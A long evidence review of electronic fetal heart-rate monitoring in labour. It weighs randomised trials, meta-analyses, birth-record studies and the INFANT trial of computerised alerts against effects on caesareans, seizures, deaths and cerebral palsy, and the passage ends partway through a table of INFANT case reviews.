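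Of the 242 women whose tracings were visible to staff, 40 (17%) had caesareans, compared with 16 (7%) of the 241 in the listening group, whose tracings were hidden. Abnormal heart patterns accounted for 15 of the 24 extra operations. The babies in the visible group did no better. Each group had two seizures, and there were two deaths in the visible group and one in the listening group. Both groups wore the sensors, so discomfort from them can't easily explain the difference in caesareans. This makes the trial the most direct evidence that seeing the tracing leads staff to operate. However, nursing may also have differed, because each woman in the listening group had her own nurse and it isn't clear whether the other women did.

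#### Dublin

MacDonald and colleagues ran a much larger trial in Dublin between 1981 and 1983, with 12,964 women. It was one of the two trials rated as high quality. Every woman had one-to-one care, and staff broke her waters within an hour of admission to check the fluid. In both groups, doctors could test blood from the baby's scalp.

In the Dublin trial, seizures fell from 27 with listening to 12 with monitoring, and 14 babies died in each group. *Dublin randomized controlled trial of intrapartum heart rate monitoring*, a table from the Geneva medical education foundation GFMER, shows that most of the extra intervention was with forceps. Forceps deliveries for fetal distress rose from 75 to 190, and all forceps deliveries from 407 to 528. Caesareans for fetal distress rose from 10 to 25, but the total rose only from 144 to 158, a difference that chance could easily explain. On these numbers,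 monitoring about 440 women prevented one seizure and led to one extra caesarean and eight extra forceps deliveries. The usual figure of 15 extra caesareans per seizure prevented therefore does not fit the largest well-conducted trial, where staff responded to the same kind of signal mostly with forceps.

*Cerebral palsy among children born during the Dublin randomised trial* (Grant, O'Brien and colleagues, 1989) followed up the children at age four. Among those who had survived seizures, three of the nine in the monitored group and three of the 21 in the listening group had cerebral palsy. Overall, 12 children in the monitored group and 10 in the listening group had cerebral palsy. Monitoring seems to have prevented mainly seizures that would not have led to cerebral palsy, though three cases in each group are too few to establish that. Of the 22 children with cerebral palsy, 15 had shown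 no abnormal neurological signs as newborns, which suggests that most of the cases were not caused by injury during labour.

#### Premature babies

The least favourable result for electronic monitoring comes from a trial with very premature babies. *A randomized trial of electronic fetal monitoring in preterm labor* (1987) covered 246 pregnancies with babies of 700 to 1,750 grams. Death rates were similar, at 14% with the monitor and 15% with listening, and caesarean rates did not differ significantly. But in the follow-up, *Effects of electronic fetal-heart-rate monitoring, as compared with periodic auscultation* (1990), 20% of the children in the monitor group had cerebral palsy at 18 months, compared with 8% in the listening group.

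Slower delivery is a possible explanation. In the follow-up, the median time from diagnosis of an abnormal heart pattern to delivery was 104 minutes with the monitor and 60 minutes with listening. In the monitored group alone, the risk of cerebral palsy rose with the duration of abnormal patterns. Perhaps staff tend to keep watching when they have a continuous tracing, but act when a nurse has heard an abnormality herself. But the monitor may also pick up abnormal patterns earlier, or pick up milder ones, in which case the longer interval is weak evidence that staff were slower to act.

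Alfirevic and colleagues think the excess of cerebral palsy may be due to chance. It rests on 16 cases against 7, and it isn't significant when the standard is 99% instead of 95%. The trial's researchers also excluded about a third of the women after randomisation because their babies weighed more than 1,750 grams. This small trial carries half the weight in the pooled risk ratio of 1.75 for cerebral palsy. In the Dublin trial alone the ratio was 1.20 (0.52–2.79), so the pooled figure is weak evidence that the monitor harms babies born at term.

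#### Athens

By contrast, Vintzileos and colleagues found fewer deaths with monitoring in a trial of 1,428 women in Athens in 1993. Two of 746 monitored babies died, against 9 of 682 in the listening group. This is the only clear reduction in deaths in any of the trials (risk ratio 0.20, 0.04–0.94). NEJM's *Electronic fetal heart monitoring vs intermittent auscultation* adds that monitored women had longer labours, more alarming heart patterns and more surgical interventions, but the babies' condition at birth and need for intensive care did not differ.

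Staff assigned women by tossing a coin on admission. Alfirevic and colleagues see the unequal group sizes as a sign of possible bias, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. A bigger weakness is that staff could easily repeat or ignore a toss if they disliked the result. More babies had acidic cord blood in the monitored group (31 against 18), which is hard to reconcile with a large benefit from catching oxygen shortage early, although chance could explain the difference.

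The Athens trial strongly affects the pooled result on deaths. Across all 11 trials, there were 50 deaths among monitored babies and 57 among the others. When Athens is excluded, there were 48 in each group.

Vintzileos also led a 1995 meta-analysis of nine of the trials, which counted only deaths from oxygen shortage. Barstow and colleagues report that it found 59% fewer of these deaths with the monitor (risk ratio 0.41, 0.17–0.98), or about one death prevented per 1,000 births. This is a sensible outcome to examine because the monitor is meant to detect oxygen shortage, but someone has to decide why each baby died, which leaves more room for error and bias than counting all deaths. If the monitor prevented one death per 1,000 births without causing others, total deaths should have fallen by as much, but outside Athens they did not.

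### Whether a blood test limited the extra caesareans

In some of the trials, staff could check a worrying tracing by testing blood from the baby's scalp, which should have let them discard some false alarms. *A controlled trial of the differential effects of intrapartum fetal monitoring*, the second Denver trial, measured the effect of this check directly by assigning 690 high-risk women to listening, the monitor alone, or the monitor with the option of a scalp blood test. Caesarean rates were 5.6%, 17.8% and 11.4%, and the newborns' condition did not differ between the groups. The test seems to have avoided about half of the extra caesareans, though the difference between the two monitored groups just misses the usual standard for statistical significance (risk ratio 0.64, confidence interval 0.40 to 1.01).

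*Randomised controlled trial of intrapartum fetal heart rate monitoring*, a later trial report, describes blood sampling in the earlier trials as tending to limit caesareans and increase births with forceps or vacuum. The pooled results weakly support this. Alfirevic and colleagues found that the monitor raised caesareans by 34% where staff had the blood test and by 63% where they didn't, but a gap that large would arise by chance fairly often (P = 0.17). Births with forceps or vacuum rose by 27% with the test and 5% without it (P = 0.04). Seizures fell by about half either way. Alfirevic and colleagues conclude that the test had no clear effect on caesareans or seizures. The hospitals with and without the test also differed in many other ways, and Dublin dominated the group that had it.

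A 2021 network meta-analysis, which Dakkak and colleagues also summarise, gives scalp blood testing even less support. It pooled 33 trials with 118,863 women, including a very large trial of computer alerts. A network analysis links trials through the methods they share, so it can estimate how listening compares with the monitor plus a blood test by using trials that compare each with the monitor alone. Emergency caesareans were less common with listening than with the monitor alone (risk ratio 0.83, 0.72–0.97), and the difference was larger when listening was compared with the monitor plus scalp blood testing (0.71, 0.63–0.80). Caesareans were therefore slightly more common when the test was added to the monitor, although the interval for that comparison included no difference.

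None of the methods in the network reduced deaths, acidaemia, low scores for the newborn's condition or admissions to intensive care. The analysis did not examine seizures, the one outcome the monitor has been shown to improve. It counts the Lund trial as a trial of listening, whereas Alfirevic and colleagues classify it as intermittent use of the monitor. Some of the direct and indirect comparisons in the analysis disagreed.

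Its estimates of the increase in caesareans are smaller than the 63% in the Cochrane review. When its ratios are inverted to compare monitoring with listening, they are equivalent to about 20% more caesareans with the monitor alone and 41% more with the monitor and blood test. In the example of 667 women, that would mean about 5 or 10 extra caesareans instead of 15. There is good evidence that monitoring increases caesareans, but the size of the increase is much less certain than the familiar figures suggest.

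### What the trials could have missed

*Fetal heart rate monitoring during labour* (1987), a Lancet review of the first eight trials, found no major advantage for the monitor in any of them. Defenders of the monitor have offered several reasons why trials might miss a real advantage.

The most important limitation of the trials is their size. Alfirevic and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 50,000 women to show that the monitor prevents one death per 1,000 births, and all the trials together had about 33,500. The confidence interval around the pooled result runs from 1.4 fewer deaths per 1,000 births to 0.8 more, so the monitor could have a benefit that most parents would care about, or it could do harm. Marco Panteghini, a reader of the review, complained that it dismissed a 14% reduction in deaths merely because the reduction wasn't statistically significant. Alfirevic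 and colleagues replied that the data also fit a considerable increase.

The trials provide even weaker evidence on cerebral palsy. If oxygen shortage during labour caused a fifth of cases and the monitor prevented all of them, the risk ratio would be 0.80, which is well inside the Dublin trial's confidence interval. Dublin, the largest trial, therefore can't distinguish a monitor that prevents every case it could from one that prevents none. At Dublin's rate of cerebral palsy, a trial would need roughly 470,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The trials haven't shown that monitoring prevents deaths or cerebral palsy, but they haven't ruled it out either.

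The evidence is more informative about common outcomes. More than 1,800 babies in the trials went to intensive care, and the risk ratio for monitoring against listening was 1.01 (0.86–1.18). That rules out a large reduction in admissions, at least under the trials' conditions.

Some non-randomised studies, including a large cohort of American births, report much greater benefits than the trials do. Small, Sidebotham and colleagues (2019), in *Intrapartum cardiotocograph monitoring and perinatal outcomes for women at risk*, reviewed 26 non-randomised studies of higher-risk women and judged most of them at critical risk of bias. The nine randomised trials they reviewed, in mixed and high-risk groups, showed no significant difference in deaths. Professional guidelines generally recommend continuous monitoring for women at higher risk, but Alfirevic and colleagues found no sign that these women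 gain more from it than low-risk women. The risk ratio for seizures was 0.67 (0.36–1.24) in high-risk women and 0.36 (0.16–0.79) in low-risk women, and caesareans roughly doubled in both groups. The high-risk result is too imprecise to show that high-risk women gain less.

Arnold and Gawrys suggest that the trials found no improvement because staff act quickly on even mildly abnormal tracings, before harm occurs. Quick action can make the tracing look like a poor predictor, but it can't mask a benefit in a randomised comparison. If it had rescued many more babies in the monitored group, that group would have had better outcomes than the listening group. The explanation works only if listening led to equally effective rescues, in which case continuous tracing added nothing.

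Staff in all the trials knew which method they were using. This is less of a problem for caesareans, since the purpose was to learn how staff behave when they have a tracing, and they can't respond to one they don't know about. It is more serious for outcomes that need judgement, such as recognising a seizure, because knowing that a baby had been monitored could have influenced the diagnosis. Most of the trials didn't report whether the people assessing newborns knew which method had been used. The paediatrician who examined the Dublin children at age four did not know their group.

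All but one of the trials comparing the monitor with listening are more than 30 years old, and equipment and training have changed since then. Alfirevic and colleagues doubt that this makes the results irrelevant, because most later additions to the monitor haven't shown substantial clinical benefits. The care given to the listening groups may be harder to reproduce than the care given to the monitored ones. Midwives and nurses in the listening groups generally followed strict schedules, often with one woman each, and could switch quickly to continuous monitoring if they heard something wrong. A midwife looking after several women may not be able to listen as carefully, and the trials don't show how the monitor compares with listening done badly.

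The remaining objection is that halving newborn seizures is a very good outcome in itself, as the obstetrician Ingemar Ingemarsson argued in a published comment on the review. He cited a Swedish study of 43 teenagers who had suffered moderate brain disturbance from oxygen shortage as newborns, mostly with seizures. Fifteen had cerebral palsy, 20 of the other 28 had cognitive problems, and only 8 had no problems. The reviewers answered that the study was about brain disturbance rather than seizures, and that the links between labour, seizures and later development remain unclear. The Dublin results also suggest that the seizures the monitor prevents may be milder than those in the Swedish study.

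Still, a count of cerebral palsy at age four would miss learning difficulties. The reviewers cite a study of children who had seizures as newborns. Some seemed normal at five but had abnormal results on detailed tests in adolescence, despite normal overall intelligence. The reviewers propose tracing the people born in the trials, who are now adults, while their medical records still exist.

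## What birth records show about doubtful readings and the response to them

The trials compared groups of women, so they provide little information about what staff saw on each tracing and how they responded. Hospital and national birth records fill some of that gap and cover far more births. But they lack the trials' random assignment, so something other than monitoring may explain a link between monitoring and an outcome.

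### Most labours include a doubtful reading

Jackson and colleagues examined tracings from more than 48,000 labours at ten American hospitals. *New study finds fetal heart rate not a good indicator* (Medical Xpress, 2011) reports that 84% of the labours included an indeterminate (Category II) tracing at some point, while only 0.1%, or about 50 labours, included a clearly abnormal (Category III) one. Tracings were indeterminate for 22% of the total time, rising to 39% in the last two hours before birth, when a decision to operate is often most pressing.

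Of the babies whose tracings stayed normal, 0.6% scored below 7 out of 10 on the Apgar scale (a quick check of a newborn's condition) at five minutes, and 0.2% went to intensive care. About half of the babies with a Category III tracing went to intensive care. Babies whose tracings spent longer in Category II near the end of labour tended to have lower Apgar scores and more admissions, but the vast majority had no short-term problems.

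*Three-Tiered Fetal Heart Rate Interpretation System and Adverse Neonatal and Maternal Outcomes* (Zullo, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2024) pooled three studies with 47,648 term births. The studies covered the last 30 to 120 minutes of the tracing.

| | Category I (normal) | Category II (indeterminate) | Category III (abnormal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tracings | 27% | 72.9% | 0.1% |
| Apgar score below 7 at five minutes | 0.74% | 1.51% | 14.63% |
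| Severe acidaemia (cord blood pH below 7.0) | 0.01% | 0.24% | 31.04% |
| Caesarean for any reason | 13.4% | 11.9% | 14.28% |

If these rates held in 100,000 labours, about 209 babies would have severe acidaemia: 3 with a normal tracing, 175 with an indeterminate one and 31 with an abnormal one. An indeterminate tracing would raise the estimated probability of severe acidaemia only from 0.21% to 0.24%, yet roughly five in six of the affected babies would have one. Staff can't sensibly operate on all the women with indeterminate tracings or ignore them.

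Some of these numbers are uncertain. One study, which Zullo and colleagues rated as poor quality, supplied 82% of the data but had no Category III tracings, so the last column covers only a few dozen babies. For severe acidaemia, the difference between normal and indeterminate tracings wasn't statistically significant.

The length of the doubtful period might be more informative than its presence. Mendez-Figueroa and Chauhan (2025) tested this in *Proportion of Time in Category II Fetal Heart Rate Tracing*, using 2,780 births at term. Obstetricians who didn't know how the babies had fared reread up to two hours of each tracing from before birth and classed 69% of the minutes as indeterminate. Serious problems, such as seizures, brain disturbance or death, affected 38 babies (1.4%). These problems were no more common when the tracing was indeterminate for at least two-thirds of the time than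 when it was indeterminate for less than a third (odds ratio 0.80, 0.27–2.35). With so few cases, the data can't rule out a doubling of the risk.

The Category II label groups together tracings that differ in features staff can see, and some of those features are more informative than the label. ACOG lists absent variability, repeated late or variable decelerations, and an unexplained rise to a fast heart rate among the signs of higher risk. Moderate variability and accelerations suggest lower risk.

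### The label depends on the reader

ACOG describes agreement between readers using the three tiers as modest, and a 2026 German study, *Physiological cardiotocography interpretation and neonatal morbidity*, still cites substantial disagreement. The study examines an alternative in which staff assess how well the baby is coping with the strain of labour, taking the mother's health into account, instead of matching the tracing to a list of patterns. When they suspect trouble, they first try to reduce the strain, for example by slowing the contractions.

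In Jackson's hospitals, 39% of the last two hours was indeterminate, while Mendez-Figueroa and Chauhan found 69%. Disagreement between readers may explain part of the gap, though the two groups of women also differed. Disagreement also makes the tracing look like a poorer predictor than it might be. If one reader calls a pattern indeterminate and another calls it normal, similar babies end up in both categories, and the outcomes of the two categories look more alike.

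Knowing the outcome can also bias a reading. A reader who knows that a baby suffered brain damage may see a clear warning in a pattern that looked merely doubtful during labour. This is why Mendez-Figueroa and Chauhan kept the outcomes from their readers. Expert witnesses in court usually know the outcome. The study of cerebral palsy by Nelson and colleagues partly avoided this bias because it used notes from the birth records, which doctors would mostly have written long before anyone diagnosed the condition. But those doctors may already have known that a baby was in poor condition at birth.

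### From turning the mother to operating

ACOG's guideline matches the first response to the likely cause. If the mother's blood pressure has dropped after an epidural, staff can move her, give her intravenous fluid, or give her a drug that raises the pressure. For late decelerations, they can also reduce or stop oxytocin, the drug that strengthens contractions. If the cord is squeezed, they can change her position or run fluid into the womb to cushion it. A flat tracing without decelerations may only mean that the baby is asleep, so they can try to wake it by touching its scalp or making a noise.

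If contractions come more than five times in ten minutes and stopping oxytocin doesn't help, ACOG suggests a drug that relaxes the womb. During pushing, the mother can push with every other contraction to give the baby time to recover.

Stopping oxytocin may stall the labour, and a stalled labour is itself a common reason for a caesarean. ACOG therefore advises staff to try all the measures that don't slow labour before they use those that do. If the tracing stays doubtful, they have to weigh its features against how close the woman is to giving birth, since waiting is easier to justify when the birth is near.

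ACOG recommends these measures strongly and rates the evidence for them as moderate, but several entries in its table rest on expert opinion. In a comment published with the abstract by Zullo and colleagues, an editor questions whether intravenous fluids or stopping oxytocin help at all, and calls for randomised trials of both. Tracings move back and forth between categories on their own, and staff step in when a tracing looks bad, so many tracings will improve afterwards whether or not the measure helped.

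Surgery is the last response to a worrying tracing. Citing a 2013 study, ACOG reports that 27.3% of first caesareans in the United States follow such a tracing. In the cohort that Mendez-Figueroa and Chauhan studied, 9.7% of women had a caesarean for this reason. The rate did not vary significantly with the share of time in Category II, and the table above shows about as many caesareans after normal tracings as after indeterminate ones. So doctors don't seem to operate because of the label alone. They probably respond to particular features of the tracing, to the progress of labour, or to habit.

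Responses to doubtful readings vary widely. *Magnitude, associated factors, and immediate outcomes of nonreassuring fetal heart rate status*, a meta-analysis from Ethiopia, found that among women whose babies had a worrying heart rate, the share who had a caesarean ranged from 16% to 87% across five studies. The babies' condition may have differed greatly between hospitals, but a range that wide suggests that local practice matters too. In the United States, a worrying tracing is more likely to be given as the reason for an unplanned caesarean when the woman is Black or Hispanic. ACOG cites this as a reason to read and manage tracings more consistently.

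An obvious remedy for a doubtful reading is a second, better test. The simplest is touching the baby's scalp, but a 2023 Cochrane review found no clear evidence that this is a safe or effective way to tell whether a baby is well. Fetal pulse oximetry, which measures the oxygen in the baby's blood with a sensor, has been tested more thoroughly. In a trial of 1,010 women, adding it to the monitor cut caesareans for a worrying tracing from 10.2% to 4.5%. Yet the total caesarean rate was 26% without the sensor and 29% with it, so caesareans for other reasons must have risen from about 16% to about 24%.

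The extra operations may have been for babies who would have needed a caesarean anyway, or doctors may have found a different reason for the same decision. Either way, a count of caesareans "for a worrying tracing", including the 27.3%, doesn't show how many operations would be avoided without the tracing.

A larger trial gave 5,341 women the sensor but hid the readings from staff for half of them. Caesarean rates were 26.3% with visible readings and 27.5% with hidden ones, and the babies did equally well. The trial had no protocol for when to deliver a baby whose oxygen was low. A later analysis that left out this trial and one other found fewer caesareans with the sensor (odds ratio 0.61, 0.39–0.96). The sensor may help only when staff have a rule for acting on its readings, but choosing which trials to leave out can easily produce such a result. ACOG recommends against routine use of the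 sensor.

### Oxygen for the mother

Staff gave mothers oxygen because a doubtful tracing might mean that the baby was short of it, and more oxygen in the mother's blood should mean more for the baby. A mask is also quick to put on, and it gave nurses a way to act on the tracing. When the tracing then recovered, the oxygen seemed to have worked, though many tracings would have recovered without it.

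The 2021 meta-analysis compared women who were given extra oxygen with women who were not. It found no improvement in the acidity of the baby's blood, other blood-gas measurements, Apgar scores or admissions to intensive care. These outcomes matter more than a better-looking tracing because they reflect the baby's condition.

ACOG issued an advisory on oxygen use in January 2022 and replaced it with a full guideline in October 2025. The guideline recommends against routine oxygen and gives that recommendation ACOG's highest ratings, strong and based on high-quality evidence. Of all the measures staff have used for a doubtful tracing, oxygen has the clearest evidence, and that evidence shows no benefit. The other measures may work better, but for decades staff had much the same grounds for trusting oxygen as they now have for trusting fluids: a plausible mechanism and a tracing that often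 improved.

### Fewer early deaths among monitored babies

Outside the trials, the strongest evidence for the monitor comes from Chen and colleagues, who analysed 1,732,211 single live births in the United States in 2004. After adjusting for known differences between the mothers, they found that monitored babies were half as likely to die in their first week (relative risk 0.50) and 25% less likely to die in their first year.

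The Skeptical OB (2011), a blog that presents the study as proof that monitoring saves lives, gives an overall rate of 0.9 deaths per 1,000 in the first week. With 89% of births monitored, a halved risk implies about 0.8 deaths per 1,000 with the monitor and 1.6 without it. If the monitor caused the whole difference, it would save about one baby per 1,200 monitored. The trials don't exclude an effect of that size.

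But the records don't show why 11% of babies went unmonitored. Some mothers may have arrived too late for anyone to attach a monitor. Staff may also have chosen not to monitor some very premature babies because they saw no realistic chance of survival. These babies would be more likely to die for reasons other than the lack of a monitor, a problem researchers call confounding.

The gap of 0.8 per 1,000 amounts to about 150 deaths among some 190,000 unmonitored births. Babies who would have died whatever staff did could account for the entire difference even if they made up fewer than one in 1,000 of those births. Statistical adjustment can remove such cases only if the birth certificate records what set them apart. A commentary in OBG Management, *Does electronic fetal heart rate monitoring reduce the risk of neonatal death?* (2011), calls these certificates notoriously unreliable and notes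 that Chen and colleagues concede this.

The commentary's other objection is that the comparison group in the birth records was simply women without a monitor, some of whom may have had hardly any checks on the baby's heart. In the trials, staff listened to the baby's heart on a strict schedule when there was no monitor. Even if the monitor saved lives in 2004, it may have done so only in comparison with poor care.

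Two results suggest that confounding is not the whole explanation. First, monitored babies had a lower risk of death in the first week, but not between one week and one year. Poverty or poor health in the mother should raise later deaths as well, whereas harm during labour should kill mostly within days. Second, seizures among high-risk babies were 35% less common with the monitor, close to the 33% reduction in the high-risk groups of the randomised trials.

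But the timing of the deaths is weaker evidence than it looks, because deaths from a hurried arrival or extreme prematurity also occur mostly in the first week. The records don't fully match the trials either. Among low-risk babies, very low Apgar scores were 46% less common with the monitor, while the network meta-analysis of trials found no improvement in low scores. The study is a reason to keep open the possibility that monitoring prevents some deaths, but it can't establish how many, or whether careful listening would prevent them too.

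### Monitoring, caesareans and cerebral palsy over time

Changes over time offer another check. Ananth and colleagues, whose team overlaps heavily with that of the 2004 study, examined more than 55 million American births from 1990 to 2004, as monitoring rose by about 12 percentage points. They linked this rise to a further 5% fall in first-week deaths among babies born at 24 to 33 weeks, and to an increase of 2 to 4% in caesareans and in forceps or vacuum births for fetal distress.

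If the monitor really halved first-week deaths, that much extra monitoring should have cut them by almost 10% across all births. The trend therefore suggests a smaller effect than the 2004 comparison does. Even the 5% is doubtful, because care for premature babies was improving over the same years, and the randomised trial in premature labour found almost identical death rates with and without the monitor. Ananth and colleagues also found no link between monitoring and newborn seizures, although the trials did. Either seizures are poorly recorded, or a real effect is hard to see in national trends.

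Critics of the monitor also cite trends. ACOG acknowledges that caesareans rose rapidly after continuous monitoring arrived, and Zullo and colleagues write that monitoring has brought more caesareans without improving the rate of cerebral palsy. The complaint is fair, since the monitor was meant to prevent cerebral palsy, but an unchanged rate is weak evidence that it prevents no cases.

Even if oxygen shortage during labour caused a fifth of cerebral palsy cases and monitoring could prevent all of them, the spread of monitoring in the United States between 1980 and 2004 would have cut the rate of cerebral palsy by only about 8%. A modest increase in the survival of very premature babies, who have a much higher risk of the condition, could hide that drop completely. Changes in how doctors diagnose and count cases could hide it too.

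The rise in caesareans also has many causes. The increase in the trials was far too small to explain the American rate, which was nearly a third by 2008. *Dynamic and heterogeneous impacts of granting and revoking elective c-section rights*, a study from Brazil, points to women's fears and preferences, doctors' convenience and pay, and hospital culture. More than 55% of births in Brazil are by caesarean, and the study adds that the world rate has nearly doubled since 2000.

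*Impact of a Structured Caesarean Reduction Strategy on Perinatal Outcomes* lists a heightened perception of risk to the baby among the causes of caesareans, and fetal monitoring could contribute to that perception. It also cites an international audit that found no further fall in deaths of mothers or newborns at caesarean rates above 19%. This suggests that many of the operations are unnecessary, but national averages can't show which ones, or how many were prompted by a monitor tracing.

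### Monitoring healthy pregnancies in Germany

In Germany, doctors often record the baby's heart rate weeks before labour, though the national maternity directives don't advise this for women at low risk. A 2026 German study compared practice with the directives, using insurance bills for women who gave birth between 2020 and 2022. *Nonsense-based CTG use* (2026), an article on Birth Small Talk, a blog critical of fetal monitoring, reports the study's main results.

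| | Low-risk women (24,679) | High-risk women (142,313) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of recordings in pregnancy | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Most recordings for one woman | 25 | 92 |
| Women with no recording | 18% | 2% |
| Caesarean rate with no recording | 3.4% | 46.5% |
| Caesarean rate with at least one | 20.1% | 33.5% |

The recordings were evidently routine for women with no medical reason for them. An earlier survey of 1,253 women insured with the German health fund Barmer, *Abschlussbericht Schwangerenvorsorge* (2024), likewise found no difference in CTG use between women with and without a medical reason for special tests. Hertle and Wende write in *Geburtshilfe und Hebammenversorgung* that since the 1950s and 1960s, medicine's successes have led doctors in German maternity care to focus increasingly on possible risks.

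The caesarean figures are more striking but harder to interpret. Low-risk women who had at least one recording were six times as likely to have a caesarean as those who had none. If the recordings caused this difference, they would account for about 80% of all caesareans in the low-risk group. That is hard to believe, because continuous monitoring during labour itself had a much smaller effect in the trials. Among high-risk women, caesareans were less common after a recording.

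Differences between the women are a more likely explanation. Low-risk women who avoid every recording may also choose midwives and birthplaces where caesareans are rare. Some high-risk women may have no recording because doctors had to deliver their babies very early, before one was due. The German researchers write that they found only a correlation, and suggest that an excessive focus on risk leads to both needless tests and harmful interventions. If that is right, removing the recordings would save women's time and insurers' money but might do little to reduce caesareans.

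## Randomised trials of computer alerts added to the fetal monitor

Staff often disagree about what a tracing shows and sometimes miss its warning signs. INFANT, the largest randomised trial of fetal monitoring so far, tested whether a computer that reads every tracing in the same way could help. It is a closer parallel to AI alerts than the older trials are.

### The case for the software

The trial's protocol, *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* (Brocklehurst, 2016), attributes the monitor's disappointing record mainly to the people reading it. In one older study of 38 babies who were badly short of oxygen at birth, staff took an average of 91 minutes to recognise a moderately abnormal tracing and 128 minutes to recognise a severely abnormal one. In another study, 74% of babies born in poor condition had received substandard care. That share fell to 23% after hospital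 staff began regular audits with feedback, rose to 32% over the next year, then fell to 9% once training in reading tracings became compulsory. Brocklehurst thought few hospitals could keep up such intensive teaching, which a computer program does not need.

A group in Plymouth, England, had developed such a program and tested it on recordings of past labours. It interpreted the tracings as well as expert obstetricians did. In labours that ended in stillbirth, it would have recommended action more than six hours before the staff acted and more than two hours before the experts would have. It failed to predict one death, while the experts and the staff each failed to predict several.

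These results are impressive, but they measure only how well the program turns a tracing into a warning. Nobody received the warnings during those labours, so the tests couldn't show how staff would respond.

### What INFANT did and found

Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)*, report on 47,062 women who gave birth in 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland between 2010 and 2013. All were at least 35 weeks pregnant, and staff had decided they needed continuous monitoring. A bedside computer displayed the tracing for every woman. For a randomly chosen half, it also interpreted the tracing and showed a blue, yellow or red alert for a mild, moderate or severe abnormality.

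The alerts didn't advise any action. The researchers taught staff how to use the software but not how to respond to an abnormal tracing, since hospitals already expected staff to know that. The researchers also ran the software on the other women's tracings, without showing staff the results, to find out when alerts would have appeared.

The main outcome combined deaths, brain disturbance serious enough to need cooling treatment, and neonatal unit stays of at least 48 hours by babies in poor condition at birth. The table also draws on the trial's full report, *Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2018). All intervals are 99% except the one for the main outcome.

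| | With alerts | Without alerts | Ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor newborn outcome | 0.7% (172 babies) | 0.7% (171 babies) | 1.01 (95%: 0.82–1.25) |
| Newborn seizures | 39 babies | 41 babies | 0.95 (0.54–1.70) |
| Marked acidity in cord blood | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.12 (0.82–1.52) |
| Caesarean (single babies) | 24.3% | 23.6% | 1.03 (0.98–1.07) |
| Blood test from the baby's scalp | 10.3% | 9.5% | 1.08 (1.01–1.16) |
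| Yellow alerts per hour, in women with at least one | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.87 (0.84–0.89) |
| Staff entries on the bedside computer per hour | 4.22 | 4.21 | 0.99 (0.95–1.03) |
| Median time from last red alert to birth | 58 minutes | 58 minutes | 0.99 (0.92–1.06) |

The result for the main outcome rules out a reduction of more than about 18%. But neonatal unit stays made up 291 of the 343 poor outcomes, so the result is mainly evidence about milder harm. There were only 13 deaths. Eighteen babies in the alert group and 21 in the control group needed cooling treatment, which is compatible with alerts doing anything from halving the need for cooling to increasing it by 60%.

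One possible benefit was that fewer babies had very low Apgar scores (below 4 at five minutes) with alerts than without, 43 against 65. The difference would be just significant at the usual 5% level, but not at the 1% level the researchers had set because they were comparing so many outcomes. Seizures and cord blood results showed no matching improvement, so chance is the more likely explanation.

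By age two, 29 children had died in the group with alerts and 35 in the group without. Development at two was also similar in both groups among the 6,707 children whose parents returned usable questionnaires. An early count had found 20 deaths in one group and 40 in the other, although the groups had been equally healthy as newborns. The researchers decided to keep following the children, and then learned that the English authority had been searching for deaths among fewer than half of the babies in the trial.

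### What staff did with the alerts

The trial would have tested very little if staff had ignored the alerts, so the researchers planned from the start to measure staff behaviour as well as health outcomes.

Staff responded somewhat to the alerts. They tested blood from the scalps of about eight more babies per 1,000 women, and yellow alerts recurred 13% less often. Brocklehurst and colleagues suggest that staff may have prevented some repeat alerts by turning the mother on her side or reducing the oxytocin, but they have no direct evidence for this. The length of labour didn't change. The staff's response made the tracings look better without making the babies measurably healthier, much as the tracing often recovered after a mother received oxygen.

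Another worry was that midwives would rely on the computer and leave women alone more. The researchers counted how often staff confirmed an entry on the bedside computer with a thumbprint, up to the first yellow alert or until the woman was fully dilated. This period was a good choice because a midwife might feel safest leaving the room then. The rate was the same in both groups. NIHR, the British research funder that paid for the trial, describes it as about one visit every 15 minutes. Entries are only a proxy for attention, because a midwife can enter data without looking hard at the tracing.

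The red alerts do not seem to have made staff deliver babies sooner. The median time from the last red alert to birth was 58 minutes, whether or not staff had seen the alert. Red alerts marked severe abnormalities, but some were not a reason to deliver the baby. A quarter of the births came within 13 minutes of the last red alert, and another quarter took more than four hours.

For the full report, the researchers also interviewed midwives and other staff at 11 sites. Midwives generally said their practice hadn't changed. Some said that alarms during the pushing stage distressed women, and staff at a few sites reported extra visits from colleagues asking about yellow and red alerts. One mother recalled her midwife responding to the on-screen messages with "I think that heartbeat's okay for the minute." The midwife was overriding the alerts, which was probably common given how many there were.

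### How often the alerts were right

Almost every woman in the alert group (97.5%) had at least one alert, and the median number was nine. About three-quarters had a yellow alert and 11% had a red one. Even if all 172 babies with a poor outcome had set off a red alert, only about 7% of the labours with a red alert would have had a poor outcome. The same calculation for yellow alerts gives 1%. These percentages are upper limits on the alerts' positive predictive value for a poor outcome, though they don't count any babies who avoided one because staff intervened.

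Philip Steer, an obstetrician among the investigators, checked a sample of 500 tracings with red alerts. Of the 473 he could read, he judged the last red alert valid in 58%, meaning that the tracing gave cause for concern, whether or not the baby turned out to be in trouble. In 27% the monitor had picked up the mother's heart rate, in 8% the software had misread harmless accelerations, and in the other 7% something else had gone wrong. The 58% therefore measures how accurately the software read the tracings and shouldn't be compared with figures on how often a red alert was followed by a poor outcome.

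The researchers had planned to measure the time from the first red alert to birth. In July 2015 they switched to the last red alert, because Steer's review had found that the first was frequently an artefact. The change was sensible, but it left the trial with no good measure of how quickly staff reacted when a real problem first appeared.

If a midwife's first red alert of the night occurs because the monitor has picked up the mother's pulse instead of the baby's, she learns that red alerts can be false alarms. We can't tell from INFANT whether this made staff slower to respond to later alerts, because the trial didn't follow individual midwives over time.

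### Whether the software or the response was at fault

A panel of an obstetrician, a neonatologist and a midwife reviewed the 71 worst cases. These were the babies who died and those who had both a poor outcome and marked acidity in the cord blood.

| | With alerts (35 babies) | Without alerts (36 babies) |
|---|---|---|
| Substandard care of any kind | 24 | 21 |
| Better care might have changed the outcome | 3 | 6 |
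| Better care would probably have changed the outcome | 14 | 13 |

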